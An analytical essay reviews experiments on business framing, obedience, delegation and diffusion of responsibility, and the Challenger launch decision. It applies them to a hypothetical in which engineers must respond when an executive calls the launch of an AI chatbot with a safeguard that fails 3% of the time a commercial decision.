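Rees and colleagues compared business and ethical frames directly by assigning them to participants at random. Participants played a version of the dictator game, in which one player divides a pot of money and the other has to accept the result. The pot held $87, but the recipient knew only that it held between $5 and $90. On the offer form, the participant stated how much the recipient would get and how big the pot was. The researchers measured dishonesty by how far the stated pot fell short of $87. The money and the recipients were imaginary, and the participants knew this.

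Because recipients couldn't refuse an offer, lying about the pot earned the participant nothing. It only made a low offer look fairer. An offer of $20 is less than a quarter of an $87 pot, but it looks like half if the participant says the pot is $40. In the 3% case, the closest equivalent would be to slightly distort the test report so that the launch looked more reasonable. That is a different failing from reporting the figure accurately and then losing interest in it.

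Study 1 had 219 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group watched a one-minute advertisement for a large tablet screen that would make offices more productive. Another watched an advertisement from the same company about a woman who uses technology to help children communicate. A third group watched people using smartphones in social settings, and a fourth watched nothing.

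The business group understated the pot by $15.25 on average and the ethical group by $5.76, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The group that watched nothing understated it by $16.09, and the smartphone group by $19.25.

Many participants in both groups probably told the truth. The standard deviations, $27.54 in the business group and $17.95 in the ethical group, were much larger than the averages. If everyone either told the truth or understated the pot by $60, the averages would imply that about 25% of the business group and 10% of the ethical group lied, and the standard deviations would be close to those observed. On this reading, the ethical advertisement kept roughly one person in seven from telling a big lie, rather than making everyone slightly more honest.

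It is also unclear how the advertisement affected viewers. It encouraged them to think about how they could have a positive impact on others, so it may simply have made them feel kinder.

The 202 students in Study 2 each spent a minute in the laboratory describing a picture of a stack of money (the business frame), the tablets of the Ten Commandments (the ethical frame) or a fish. After exclusions, 179 students remained. Those who saw the money understated the pot by about $9 more than those who saw the commandments, but the difference was only marginally significant.

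The students also answered questions about how they had made the decision. Those in the business group reported weighing their own costs and benefits more, caring less about the recipient and thinking less abstractly. In the statistical model, these three processes accounted for about $8 of the $9 difference, though the contribution of abstract thinking was not significant on its own. Because the students answered the questions after playing the game, their answers are limited evidence of how a business frame works. Someone who has just lied to a recipient may say that they weren't thinking much about the recipient's interests even if they were.

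The remaining three studies avoided this problem by changing how people thought before they made the offer. Participants first wrote about what goes into making a business decision or an ethical decision, and then completed words such as "profit" or "virtue". In Study 3a, with 137 people, some also listed the costs and benefits to themselves of their planned offer. In Study 3b, with 151 people, some wrote about how the decision would affect them, and others about how it would affect both them and the recipient. In Study 3c, 210 people wrote about their activities either next Monday or on a Monday two years away, because imagining the distant future makes people think more abstractly.

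The table gives the average amounts by which participants understated the pot in Study 1 and in these three studies.

| Study | What participants did besides the framing task | Business frame | Ethical frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | $15.25 | $5.76 |
| 3a | Nothing | $21.89 | $5.45 |
| 3a | Weighed costs and benefits to themselves | $16.29 | $22.88 |
| 3b | Considered the effect on themselves | $26.15 | $6.42 |
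| 3b | Considered the effect on themselves and the recipient | $12.85 | $10.46 |
| 3c | Wrote about next Monday | $18.75 | $12.05 |
| 3c | Wrote about a Monday in two years | $7.77 | $14.69 |

In Study 3a, weighing costs and benefits eliminated the ethical frame's advantage in honesty but made no significant difference under the business frame. In Study 3b, thinking about the recipient roughly halved dishonesty among people with a business frame. In Study 3c, thinking about the distant future also made people with a business frame more honest, and they lied less on average than people with an ethical frame. What people thought about within a frame mattered about as much as the frame itself, so a business frame does not reliably make people dishonest.

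Rees and colleagues go a bit far in taking the result of Study 3a as a warning to organisations that routinely promote cost-benefit analysis. The participants considered only the costs and benefits to themselves, whereas a competent analysis of the 3% failure rate would count the cost to a hospital whose network goes down. Such an analysis might have more in common with Study 3b. A closer analogy to Study 3a would be an engineer who has to explain how a delay would affect the team's bonus.

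### Business framing compared with no framing

In Study 1, people given a business frame were no more dishonest than those who had watched nothing. In Study 2, students who saw money did not differ significantly from those who saw a fish. Rees and colleagues suggest that business may be the default frame, at least for decisions like these, and that people behave differently only when prompted to consider ethics.

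If they are right, a commercial label does harm by removing an ethical frame that was already there. Suppose the engineers have been discussing what would happen to patients if someone used the chatbot to break into a hospital's network. The executive's remark about the launch date could stop them from seeing the problem this way. But if they have only been discussing pass marks and deadlines, the remark would probably change very little. Forbidding executives from using the word "commercial" wouldn't help much in that case either, because somebody would still have to bring up the patients.

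What people think about by default may differ between work and an online game, though. An engineer whose job is to build safeguards presumably starts by thinking about their purpose. A commercial label would then have more of that thinking to displace than it did among people dividing imaginary money.

The evidence that business framing is harmless compared with no framing is also weaker than it looks. Study 1 had about 55 people in each group, and their answers varied widely, so the difference between the business group and the group that watched nothing is uncertain by about $10 in either direction. The study could easily have missed a harmful effect of business framing as large as the benefit it found from ethical framing. In Study 2, the students who saw the fish understated the pot by $5.66 less than those who saw money, as one would expect if business framing did some harm. Rees and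 her co-authors then dropped the neutral groups from Studies 3a to 3c, so those studies cannot show whether business framing is worse than no framing.

### Changing hats

A label could also work by switching people to a different role. In one experiment by Leavitt and colleagues on people with two occupations, engineer-managers wrote about acting as either a manager or an engineer, then judged whether illegal "gifting" was acceptable. More than 50% of those who wrote about acting as a manager thought it was, compared with 13% of those who wrote about acting as an engineer. The research also included 128 army medics, who have obligations as both soldiers and medical staff.

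The engineer-manager experiment comes closest to telling an engineer to think like a manager. Its participants hold both roles, and the researchers chose which one each person would think about. Having the researchers choose is an important advantage over the 94% and 44% figures, because an inclination to approve of gifts cannot explain why someone was in the manager group.

It still differs from the 3% case because managers deal with gifts and many engineers don't. A manager may know of companies that give them and have heard the usual justifications, while an engineer may only know that they are illegal. With a failing safeguard, the engineer has the detailed knowledge. A change of role might have less effect on a judgment that depends on that knowledge, or more effect if thinking as a manager leads the engineer to set it aside.

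Writing about oneself as a manager also takes more time and thought than hearing an executive call a date "commercial." The participants judged whether something was acceptable, which is easier than deciding whether to do it. An engineering director could agree as a manager that a 3% failure rate is acceptable, then find it hard to sign the release as an engineer.

Everyone in the experiment had two occupations, so it cannot show whether a junior tester with no management role would be unaffected. A fair comparison would put testers and engineering directors through the same exercise, because business framing, unlike a switch of roles, could affect both equally.

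### Replications and other doubts

Study 2 by Rees and her co-authors borrowed its images from research that has not replicated well. Its use of the Ten Commandments comes from a 2008 experiment by Mazar, Amir and Ariely, in which people who had tried to recall the commandments cheated less on a later test. In 2018, Verschuere and colleagues pooled repeats of this experiment from 19 laboratories, with 4,674 participants. When people had a chance to cheat, those who had recalled the commandments claimed slightly *more* correct answers than those who had done a neutral task, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

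The record for money priming is also poor. Klein and colleagues tested one version in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people in 2014 and found no effect on how people viewed the social system. In many other published experiments, reminders of money made people pay more attention to prices or adopt a more businesslike attitude. Lodder and colleagues pooled 246 experiments in 2019 and found a modest average effect, but also signs that results showing no effect had gone unpublished. These findings make Study 2 and the four studies by Kouchaki and colleagues less convincing.

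Failed attempts to influence people with a picture of money matter less for the rest of the paper by Rees and colleagues. The advertisements in Study 1 and the writing exercises in Studies 3a to 3c are more substantial than a glimpse of money, though the word puzzles in the later studies resemble those in priming research. The failed attempts also don't show that a sentence from someone's boss would have no effect.

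In these studies, the p-value is 0.03 for the main comparison in Study 1, and 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04 for the key interactions in Studies 3a, 3b and 3c. If each study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, about three in five such results should be below 0.01, and none of these is. This suggests that the studies were too small to estimate the effects well and that a repeat could find much smaller ones, though it doesn't prove that the effects are false. The paper also misreports a p-value in Study 3a. The test of whether weighing costs and benefits increased lying under an ethical frame gives about 0.009, but the paper prints it as less than 0.001. The result is still significant, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

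The researchers also mention earlier studies, left out of the paper, that failed to support another of their hypotheses: that people with a business frame think more about themselves. The five published studies are therefore a selection from a longer series.

The checks on the framing give limited evidence that it worked. In Study 1, participants had to name the mindset they had adopted after watching the video. More than 90% of the business and ethical groups gave the expected answer, but an attentive participant could have guessed it from the advertisement. In Studies 3a to 3c, participants were asked what kind of decision they had written about, so a correct answer shows only that they remembered the task.

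A more familiar objection is that the money was imaginary. Rees and colleagues reply that comparisons between real and hypothetical dictator games have been inconclusive, and that people's sense of what others expect of them may matter more than the payoffs. This defence is reasonable for studies of how people divide money, but less persuasive for studies of lying, because a lie to an imaginary recipient harms nobody. Someone who has just written about business decisions may understate the pot because bluffing seems like the right way to play a business game, even if they would never do the same to a colleague.

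Kopelman and colleagues defend laboratory work more generally, citing a comparison across several fields of research in which laboratory and field studies found effects of similar kind and size. This comparison is a reason not to dismiss the framing experiments just because they took place in a laboratory or online. It doesn't show what would happen if the participants were engineers, the harm was physical and the person who framed the decision also decided their pay.

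### The missing test of felt responsibility

None of these experiments measured how responsible engineers felt for a physical danger after a leader called the decision commercial. Tenbrunsel and Messick measured how people saw a decision and whether they cooperated. Rees and her co-authors measured lying and what people were thinking about, and Leavitt and his co-authors measured moral judgments. These results bear on whether a frame or a role changes people's choices, but not on whether people feel less responsible for them.

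A little evidence links feeling responsible to acting. Kopelman and colleagues describe a study by Guagnano and others in which people who felt personally responsible were more willing to pay for environmental improvements. But this is a correlation with what people said they would pay, and people who already cared about the environment may have been more inclined both to feel responsible and to say they would pay.

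They also describe experiments by Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland on groups that could discuss a shared problem before anyone decided whether to contribute. People who had taken part in a discussion cooperated about 30% more often than people who hadn't, even when their own contribution would do little to solve the problem. The best-fitting explanation was that they felt bound by commitments they had made. Anonymity made no difference, which suggests that they weren't just afraid of what others would think. In a stricter follow-up, 32% of participants broke their commitments. An engineer who promised before the tests to object to any failure rate above 1% might therefore keep that promise even after hearing that the date is commercial, and even if she doubts that objecting will help. However, no one in the experiments had a boss telling them that the matter was closed.

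An experiment could test whether the "commercial" label itself changes how engineers respond to a safety risk. Engineers would review a realistic test report in which a safeguard fails 3% of the time, then receive one of three messages from an executive. All three messages would give the launch date and claim the same authority over it. The first would also call the date a commercial decision, the second would add nothing, and the third would ask who could get hurt if the safeguard failed. The engineers would then choose whether to request more tests, record an objection or approve the report.

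The experiment needs the message with no label. Without it, the experiment would have the same problem as Studies 3a to 3c and could not show whether the label "commercial" does any harm on its own. The researchers should also wait until the engineers have acted before asking how responsible they feel, and perhaps ask only half of them, since the question itself might make them think about ethics.

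The experiment would need more participants than most of these studies had. If 60% of engineers would normally object and the label cut this to 45%, the experiment would need about 173 engineers in each group, or about 520 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between directors and junior testers would take considerably more.

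## Experiments on orders and delegated decisions

An executive who calls a launch date commercial also claims the right to set it, and that claim could affect engineers more than the word "commercial" does. The framing experiments cannot test this because their participants took no orders. Other psychologists and economists have studied what people do, and how responsible they feel, when someone else gives the order or makes the decision.

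### A business reason from the boss

*Just Doing Business* (Brief, Dietz and colleagues, 2000) reports two hiring experiments that combined an order with a commercial reason. In both, a superior in the organisation gave some participants a business justification for discriminating against Black applicants, while others received no justification. In the second experiment, another group heard the justification from someone without legitimate authority.

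People discriminated more when a legitimate superior gave the business reason than when nobody gave one. In the second experiment, they also discriminated more when the reason came from a legitimate superior than when it came from someone without authority. So in the 3% case, a salesperson who calls the launch date commercial should influence the engineers less than an executive who says the same thing.

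A superior who gives a business reason for discriminating also reveals what the company wants. Testing whether the reason itself adds anything would require comparing this superior with one who asks for discrimination without explaining why. Brief and colleagues also studied participants' own prejudice, which raises the possibility that a business reason mainly helps people who already want an excuse. In the 3% case, those might be engineers who are tired of working on the safeguard.

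The participants themselves discriminated, whereas the executive in the 3% case asks nobody to do anything wrong. The experiment is closer to a case in which the executive tells an engineer to drop the hardest tests "for commercial reasons".

### Obedience or belief in the cause

In Milgram's obedience experiments, which Bandura relied on, an experimenter told participants to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the baseline version, 65% of participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

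Milgram thought that participants who obeyed had entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as instruments of the experimenter. His explanation resembles Bandura's displacement of responsibility.

Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2016), in *Questioning authority*, argue instead for "engaged followership", the view that participants continued because they identified more with the experimenter and his scientific goals than with the learner. Their best evidence is how participants responded to the experimenter's prompts, which ranged from "Please continue" to "You have no choice, you must continue". The more a prompt sounded like an order, the less people complied, which is odd if they were mainly obeying orders.

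The sequence of prompts partly explains this, since only people who had already resisted several times heard the last one. But when Haslam and his co-authors tested the prompts in a controlled experiment, the most effective was "The experiment requires that you continue". Compliance also depended on whom participants could identify with. It was much lower when the experimenter was out of the room, or when the learner was in the same room as the participant or was a friend or relative.

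Milgram's 65% figure is a poor estimate of how often people obey. According to Haslam and colleagues, critics have shown that the experimenter departed from his script to reassure doubtful participants, and Gina Perry argues that Milgram suppressed versions of the experiment in which people disobeyed. Later experiments with less extreme procedures have still produced similar effects.

Some evidence doesn't fully fit either account. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a textbook chapter, describes participants who stressed the correct answers to help the learner, which someone acting as a mere instrument would not do. But it also cites work by Burger and others suggesting that people who feel personally responsible are more likely to resist. That work analysed participants' comments, so people who had resisted may simply have described themselves as responsible.

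The two accounts make different predictions about staff who believe in their company's mission. Suppose the engineers in the 3% case joined because they think their company will develop AI more safely than its competitors. If Milgram was right, the executive's authority makes them feel less responsible, and their belief in the mission matters little. If Haslam and Reicher are right, the believers are the most likely to go along. "This is a commercial call" might then be a weak way to persuade them, because it sounds like an order and doesn't mention the mission. "We need this launch to stay ahead of less careful companies" should work better.

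People who believe in their leaders' goals might also act before anyone asks. In *Working Toward the Experimenter*, Reicher, Haslam and Smith describe "creative followership", in which people find their own ways to advance what they take to be their leaders' goals. An engineer might relax the safeguard's pass mark without any instruction from the executive.

Such an engineer has not handed off responsibility. She would happily sign the release and defend it afterwards, so requiring her signature would not help much. Meeting the staff of a hospital that had suffered an attack might help more, because it would give her someone else to identify with. Many of Milgram's participants were similarly content with what they had done once he explained its scientific value. Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015), in *'Happy to have been of service'*, consider this inconsistent with the agentic state.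 However, people who have just learned that they agreed to hurt someone have an obvious reason to embrace a noble explanation.

### Feeling less responsible under orders

In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) asked people how responsible they felt in an experiment where the harm was real rather than acted. Participants took turns as agent and victim. On each of 60 trials, the agent pressed one of two keys. One key earned the agent money by harming the victim, either financially or with a painful shock, and the other did neither. The agent sometimes chose freely and sometimes followed the orders of an experimenter standing next to her.

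In an experiment with about 20 people, participants rated their responsibility at 87% on average when they chose freely and 35% when they followed orders. This is some of the most direct evidence that people feel less responsible when someone else decides. They may not be mistaken, though, because people who follow orders have less control over what happens.

The researchers also used an indirect measure that participants would find harder to manipulate. Each key press produced a tone after a short delay, which agents estimated. People usually perceive a shorter delay when they act voluntarily. In the first experiment, the average estimate was 370 milliseconds when agents chose freely and 437 when they followed orders, and orders had about the same effect whether or not the agent hurt the victim. This suggests that the lower ratings weren't only an attempt to avoid blame. But the test measures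 what people experience in the second after pressing a key, and a safeguard may fail weeks after an engineer last worked on it.

In *Only giving orders?* (2018), Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard let participants give the orders too. Groups of three women took turns as commander, agent and victim. Agents again felt less responsible under orders (41%) than when they chose freely (89%). Commanders rated themselves 82% responsible for what they ordered. The commanders' and agents' ratings under orders add up to more than 100%, so an executive can accept substantial responsibility without the engineers losing all of theirs.

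On the indirect measure, commanders estimated the delay at 477 milliseconds when they gave orders and 475 when they only watched the agent choose. Although they said they were responsible, they did not seem to experience the shock as something they had done. They also ordered slightly more shocks than they gave as free agents, about 32 out of 60 compared with 29. An executive might likewise sincerely accept responsibility for the 3% and still be less troubled by it than the engineer who has to switch the product on.

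Individual responses varied widely around the averages. In the 2016 experiment, the standard deviation of the ratings under orders was 23 percentage points. A later brain-imaging study, *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021), suggests that brain processes involved in planning and carrying out actions may help preserve a sense of accountability under coercion.

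These experiments do not show that feeling less responsible makes people do more harm. When agents were under orders, the person in charge decided how many shocks to give, so the agents' feelings had little chance to affect the number.

### Who gets the blame

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how responsible people hold someone else for a decision. Groups of four students in Zurich divided 20 points, each worth about $2.40. Player A could choose a fair split, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair split, with 9 points each for A and B and 1 each for the two recipients. A could also leave the choice to B, who then had to make it.

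One of the recipients could spend a point to take up to 7 points from the other players. After an unfair split, a recipient who punished anyone had nothing left, yet many were willing to do it. The table shows how A fared on average.

| What happened | A's points | Points taken from A as punishment | Points A kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chose the fair split | 5 | 0.19 | 4.81 |
| A chose the unfair split | 9 | 4.27 | 4.73 |
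| A delegated and B chose the fair split | 5 | 0.24 | 4.76 |
| A delegated and B chose the unfair split | 9 | 1.31 | 7.69 |

When A delegated, B chose the unfair split 40% of the time. Delegating therefore earned A an average of 0.4 × 7.69 + 0.6 × 4.76 = 5.93 points, more than A could expect from choosing either split directly. B had much less to gain, because recipients took 3.96 points from a B who chose the unfair split, leaving B with 5.04.

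Many students in A's position seem to have understood this. Only 17% delegated when recipients could not punish anyone, compared with 56% when recipients could. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and recipients did not learn to punish A more.

In the 3% case, the executive takes the decision away from the engineers instead of delegating it to them, and should therefore attract most of the blame. When A chose the unfair split directly, recipients took only 0.75 points from B, who had no say. An executive who mainly wanted to avoid blame would do better to ask the engineers to decide whether the safeguard is ready than to call the decision commercial. The label may be more useful to engineers who want to be able to blame someone else. All this depends on people knowing who decided, though. The recipients knew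 who had made each choice, whereas a hospital rarely knows who approved a release.

People can shift some blame to chance. In another version, A could roll a die instead of choosing, with a 40% chance of the unfair split. Recipients took 2.98 points from A if the die produced the unfair split, compared with 4.64 if A chose it. A company might similarly reduce its blame by releasing any product that passes an automatic test, even if somebody chose a lenient pass mark.

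Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility based on how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. It explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure of bad intentions and 21% for one based on the outcome alone.

Suppose the safeguard initially has a 20% chance of shipping unrepaired. The engineers could repair it, but they leave the decision to an executive who approves half of such launches. That raises the probability to 50%, and the executive's approval raises it to 100%. The engineers account for 30 of the 80 percentage points of increase, so they get 38% of the responsibility. If the executive approves 95% of such launches, the engineers account for 75 of the 80 points, or 94%. This model describes how people assign blame, not who deserves it. It explains why "it was the executive's decision" is unconvincing when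 it comes from engineers who knew what the executive would decide.

### Choosing someone else to do it

Delegating a decision can also make the outcome worse for the people it affects. In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

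Bartling and Fischbacher attribute this result to diffusion of responsibility, in which the person who delegates feels less responsible and the agent feels that they are just carrying out orders. Hiring may also matter. An agent who gives away too much of the employer's money risks not being hired again, so the employer never has to ask for a selfish decision. Similarly, if an executive has replaced two release managers who delayed launches, the third will know not to delay one without being told.

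Delegation doesn't always hurt the recipient. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, also let people choose between dividing money themselves and passing the decision to an agent. Those who kept the decision gave recipients less than agents did, and people who delegated in most rounds gave more than those who usually kept control. So an executive who insists on deciding personally may do so because they care less about the safeguard, while one who leaves the decision to the engineers may want them to be careful.

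The amount of money people give to recipients only indirectly shows how responsible they feel. Feess et al. (2024), in *Estimating peoples’ dilution of responsibility through delegation*, registered an online experiment to measure this feeling in money. People can pay to make a selfish division more likely, and either they or a randomly chosen agent will make the decision. If someone would pay $1.00 when deciding personally but $1.50 when an agent decides, the extra 50 cents is an estimate of how much delegation eases their conscience.

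### Groups in which no one is decisive

An engineer may also feel that nothing depends on her because any of her colleagues could approve the release. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) tested whether people act on this thought by offering them €10 to let a mouse die. They used healthy mice that the laboratory would otherwise have killed, but participants learned this only afterwards.

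When people decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Each person who agreed to the killing got €10, and all eight mice died if even one person agreed. In these groups, 58.6% of people took the money, and every mouse died.

The loss of all the mice makes the change in behaviour look larger than it was. Even if people in groups had been no more willing to kill than people on their own, the chance that all eight would refuse would have been only 0.54⁸, or about 0.7%, so the rule alone would have killed nearly all the mice. Deciding in a group increased the share of people willing to kill by about 13 percentage points, which was only just statistically significant. Falk and colleagues found a larger increase when people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. The share who kept the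 money rose from 39.7% among people deciding alone to 58.3% in groups.

They explain this with a calculation. Suppose someone would feel as bad about the deaths of eight mice as about losing €50. She would refuse €10 if the decision were hers alone. In a group, her refusal saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of that, refusing prevents an expected loss of only €5, so she takes the €10.

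People who thought they were less likely to be decisive were more willing to kill mice. This could be because people who wanted the money told themselves that others would take it too. In the charity experiment, however, outside observers made similar estimates of the chance of being decisive, so these beliefs were probably not just excuses. Most participants overestimated the chance. About 18% of those who were certain they could not save the mice still refused the money.

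These results don't show that people in groups felt less responsible, because some may have felt just as responsible but concluded that refusing was pointless. For engineers, whether refusing has any effect depends on the approval rule. If any one of eight engineers can approve a release, each refusal is probably futile. An engineer knows her objection will work if any one of them can block the release, although she may be tempted to leave objecting to somebody else.

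### How engineering teams differ

Most of these experiments brought together people who barely knew each other. Even in the ten-round version of their game, Bartling and Fischbacher kept reshuffling the groups, so nobody had to go on working with a person they had left to take the blame. A team lead who did this to an engineer would have to keep working with her. That should discourage the practice, but working together could also make engineers more reluctant to object to a boss they like. If the engaged-followership account is right, such loyalty makes compliance more likely.

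The stakes were also small. A shock earned the agent five cents in the 2018 experiment, whereas an engineer who delays a launch could lose a bonus or a job. A failed safeguard could also do more harm than a shock, so it is hard to say whether engineers would go along more or less often. The experiments therefore don't show that engineers' sense of responsibility would fall from 87% to 35%, or that their willingness to approve a release would rise by 13 percentage points.

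None of the participants had a professional duty to protect the victim, the recipients or the mice. An engineer who takes the duty to protect the public seriously may give up responsibility less easily than a student who came to earn some money. But the students knew exactly what each option would do, so they had less reason than engineers to defer to someone better informed.

The biggest difference between these experiments and engineering may be time. Most of the economic games lasted about an hour and offered two or three options. An engineer can run more tests, put an objection in writing, find colleagues who agree and raise the matter again a month later. More time doesn't necessarily help, though. When Falk and colleagues unexpectedly repeated the charity experiment, people deciding alone behaved much as before. But people in groups had just learned that someone in their group had destroyed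 the donation, and the share of them who kept the money rose from 58.3% to 70.8%. Engineers who have watched several objections fail might give up in the same way.

In another version of the charity experiment, the eight people decided one after another and could see what the others had done. About 95% kept the money once someone had destroyed the donation, but only about a third did while it was still intact. Engineers may similarly be more willing to object if they know that nobody has approved the release yet and it can still be stopped.

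## Two engineering failures: the Challenger launch and the GM ignition switch

Unlike the participants in those experiments, some engineers had spent months worrying about a real product before two of the best-documented failures in American engineering. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A senior manager had declared the launch a management decision. In 2002, General Motors (GM) approved an ignition switch that could slip out of position while a car was moving. Engineers classed the fault as an inconvenience to customers, and GM did not recall the cars until 2014.

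### The night before the Challenger launch

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the launch site in Florida would be well below freezing overnight. The forecast for the launch was 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had leaked past some of the primary rings.

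Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, called a meeting of engineers and phoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site. McDonald later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had asked Ebeling to involve Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. McDonald wanted the launch temperature to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

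The main teleconference began at 8:45 that evening. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected seals from earlier flights, explained why the cold worried him. When a booster ignites, gas pressure pushes the primary O-ring into place within a fraction of a second. A cold ring is harder and moves more slowly, and Boisjoly compared using one to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the primary ring sealed too late, the joint might already have opened too far for the second ring to seal it.

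Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He knew only that the launch would be "away from goodness in the current data base". Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot had been much worse on the cold flight. Lund then presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch with O-rings colder than 53°F.

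NASA's managers disliked Thiokol's advice not to launch. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, disputed the engineers' reasoning. He later accepted that he might have used some of the words in a famous quotation attributed to him: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He said his point was that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

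Joseph Kilminster, who managed the booster programme at Thiokol, at first supported his engineers. He then asked for five minutes to talk in private, and Thiokol muted its line for about half an hour.

According to Boisjoly, the caucus opened with Jerry Mason, Thiokol's senior vice president, saying a management decision was necessary. About ten engineers were in the room. One of them, Arnold Thompson, walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed the managers his photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he wasn't persuading them. Mason then said again that they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager worked out the case for launching and did not poll the engineers.

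At about 11 p.m., Kilminster told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed or had anything to add, and nobody spoke up.

McDonald had spent the caucus in Florida arguing with Mulloy. He said that if something went wrong, he wouldn't want to tell a board of inquiry that he had approved flying the booster outside the conditions it had qualified for. NASA wanted Thiokol's recommendation in writing. McDonald testified that he refused to sign it, and Kilminster signed instead. Mulloy said he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster signed all such documents. McDonald then cited ice on the launch pad and bad weather where ships would recover the boosters as further reasons to wait. His refusal to sign kept his name off a recommendation he thought was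 wrong, but it could not stop the launch because someone else was entitled to sign.

### Having to prove the launch unsafe

William Rogers, who chaired the Commission, asked Lund why he had changed his mind when he changed his hat. Lund answered that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers looked for proof that the seals would fail but couldn't find it. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He did not notice that the burden of proof had been reversed until several days later.

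When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision goes against whoever has the burden of proof, so the same data can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the data are compatible with any chance of a leak between 0.5% and 40%. If engineers must show that the chance is below 1% before a launch, they can't, and the shuttle stays on the ground. If they must instead show that the chance is above 20% to stop a launch, they can't do that either, and the shuttle flies.

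The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved the seals would fail, because five of them didn't. The two boosters had six joints between them, and only one leaked disastrously. If each joint independently had a one-in-six chance of failing, an engineer who predicted that a particular joint would fail would probably be wrong, even though the chance of at least one failure would be about two in three.

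The engineers could have made a stronger case from data they already had. The argument that night was about flights with damaged seals, which included both warm and cold flights. A later chapter of the Commission's report also counts the flights without damage. Seals were damaged on all four flights below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 0.3%. So "inconclusive" fairly described the evidence the engineers presented, but not the full records.

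Lund's explanation is a little convenient for him, since it attributes the pressure to NASA. But if it is true, he may have changed his advice without feeling any less responsible for it. He would still have been treating the launch as a technical question, but demanding the wrong kind of answer. Similarly, in the 3% case, an executive could ask the engineers to prove that the safeguard would lead to an attack on a hospital, which they could not do even if an attack was quite likely.

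### Who handed off what

Lund is the best real example of the role switch that Leavitt and colleagues produced in their engineer-managers. He was both an engineer and a manager, his superior told him which role to adopt, and his advice changed. But he helped make the decision, as a manager, rather than leaving it to somebody else.

Boisjoly came closer to handing off responsibility. He testified that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's input and then decide, "and so there was no point in me doing anything any further". He left the room feeling badly defeated, but believed he had done all he could to stop the launch.

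By Boisjoly's account, Mason called for a management decision at the start of the caucus, and Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing after that. They gave up because nobody was listening, not because they had handed responsibility to management. Boisjoly's respect for management's right to decide may better explain why he said nothing when Reinartz invited disagreement. That silence could have been important, because William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. He said this in hindsight, when the claim was easy to make.

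Ebeling held himself responsible, although he had raised the alarm that afternoon and had less authority than any of the four managers who reversed the advice. Thirty years later, shortly before he died, he told the American broadcaster NPR that he still blamed himself for failing to stop the launch. His guilt shows that an engineer can lose control of a decision and still feel responsible for it. It is weaker evidence of what he felt that evening, because he had since watched the shuttle explode.

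The clearest handoffs were at NASA, where three men could each cite a procedure that made informing the people in charge somebody else's job. Reinartz decided not to tell the officials above him in the launch chain about the dispute. Mulloy spoke to one of those officials late that night about the weather in the recovery area but didn't mention the O-rings, because he thought Thiokol had resolved the issue and that it belonged at his own level. Lucas heard at about 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and had then recommended launching. He didn't pass this on either, and told the Commission, "That is not the reporting channel."

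Hardy's promise not to overrule Thiokol had a similar effect. Thiokol could have used it as a veto, but Marshall's managers had already made clear which answer they wanted. Once Thiokol gave that answer, the managers could say they had followed the contractor's recommendation, much as players in Bartling and Fischbacher's game could shift the blame for an unfair split by delegating the decision.

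### Customer pressure or years of accepted damage

The Commission blamed a flawed process. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the engineers' objections. They also did not know that NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, or that Mulloy had waived it six times in a row. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. On this account, putting on the "management hat" meant making a commercial decision, even though nobody is known to have mentioned money in the caucus.

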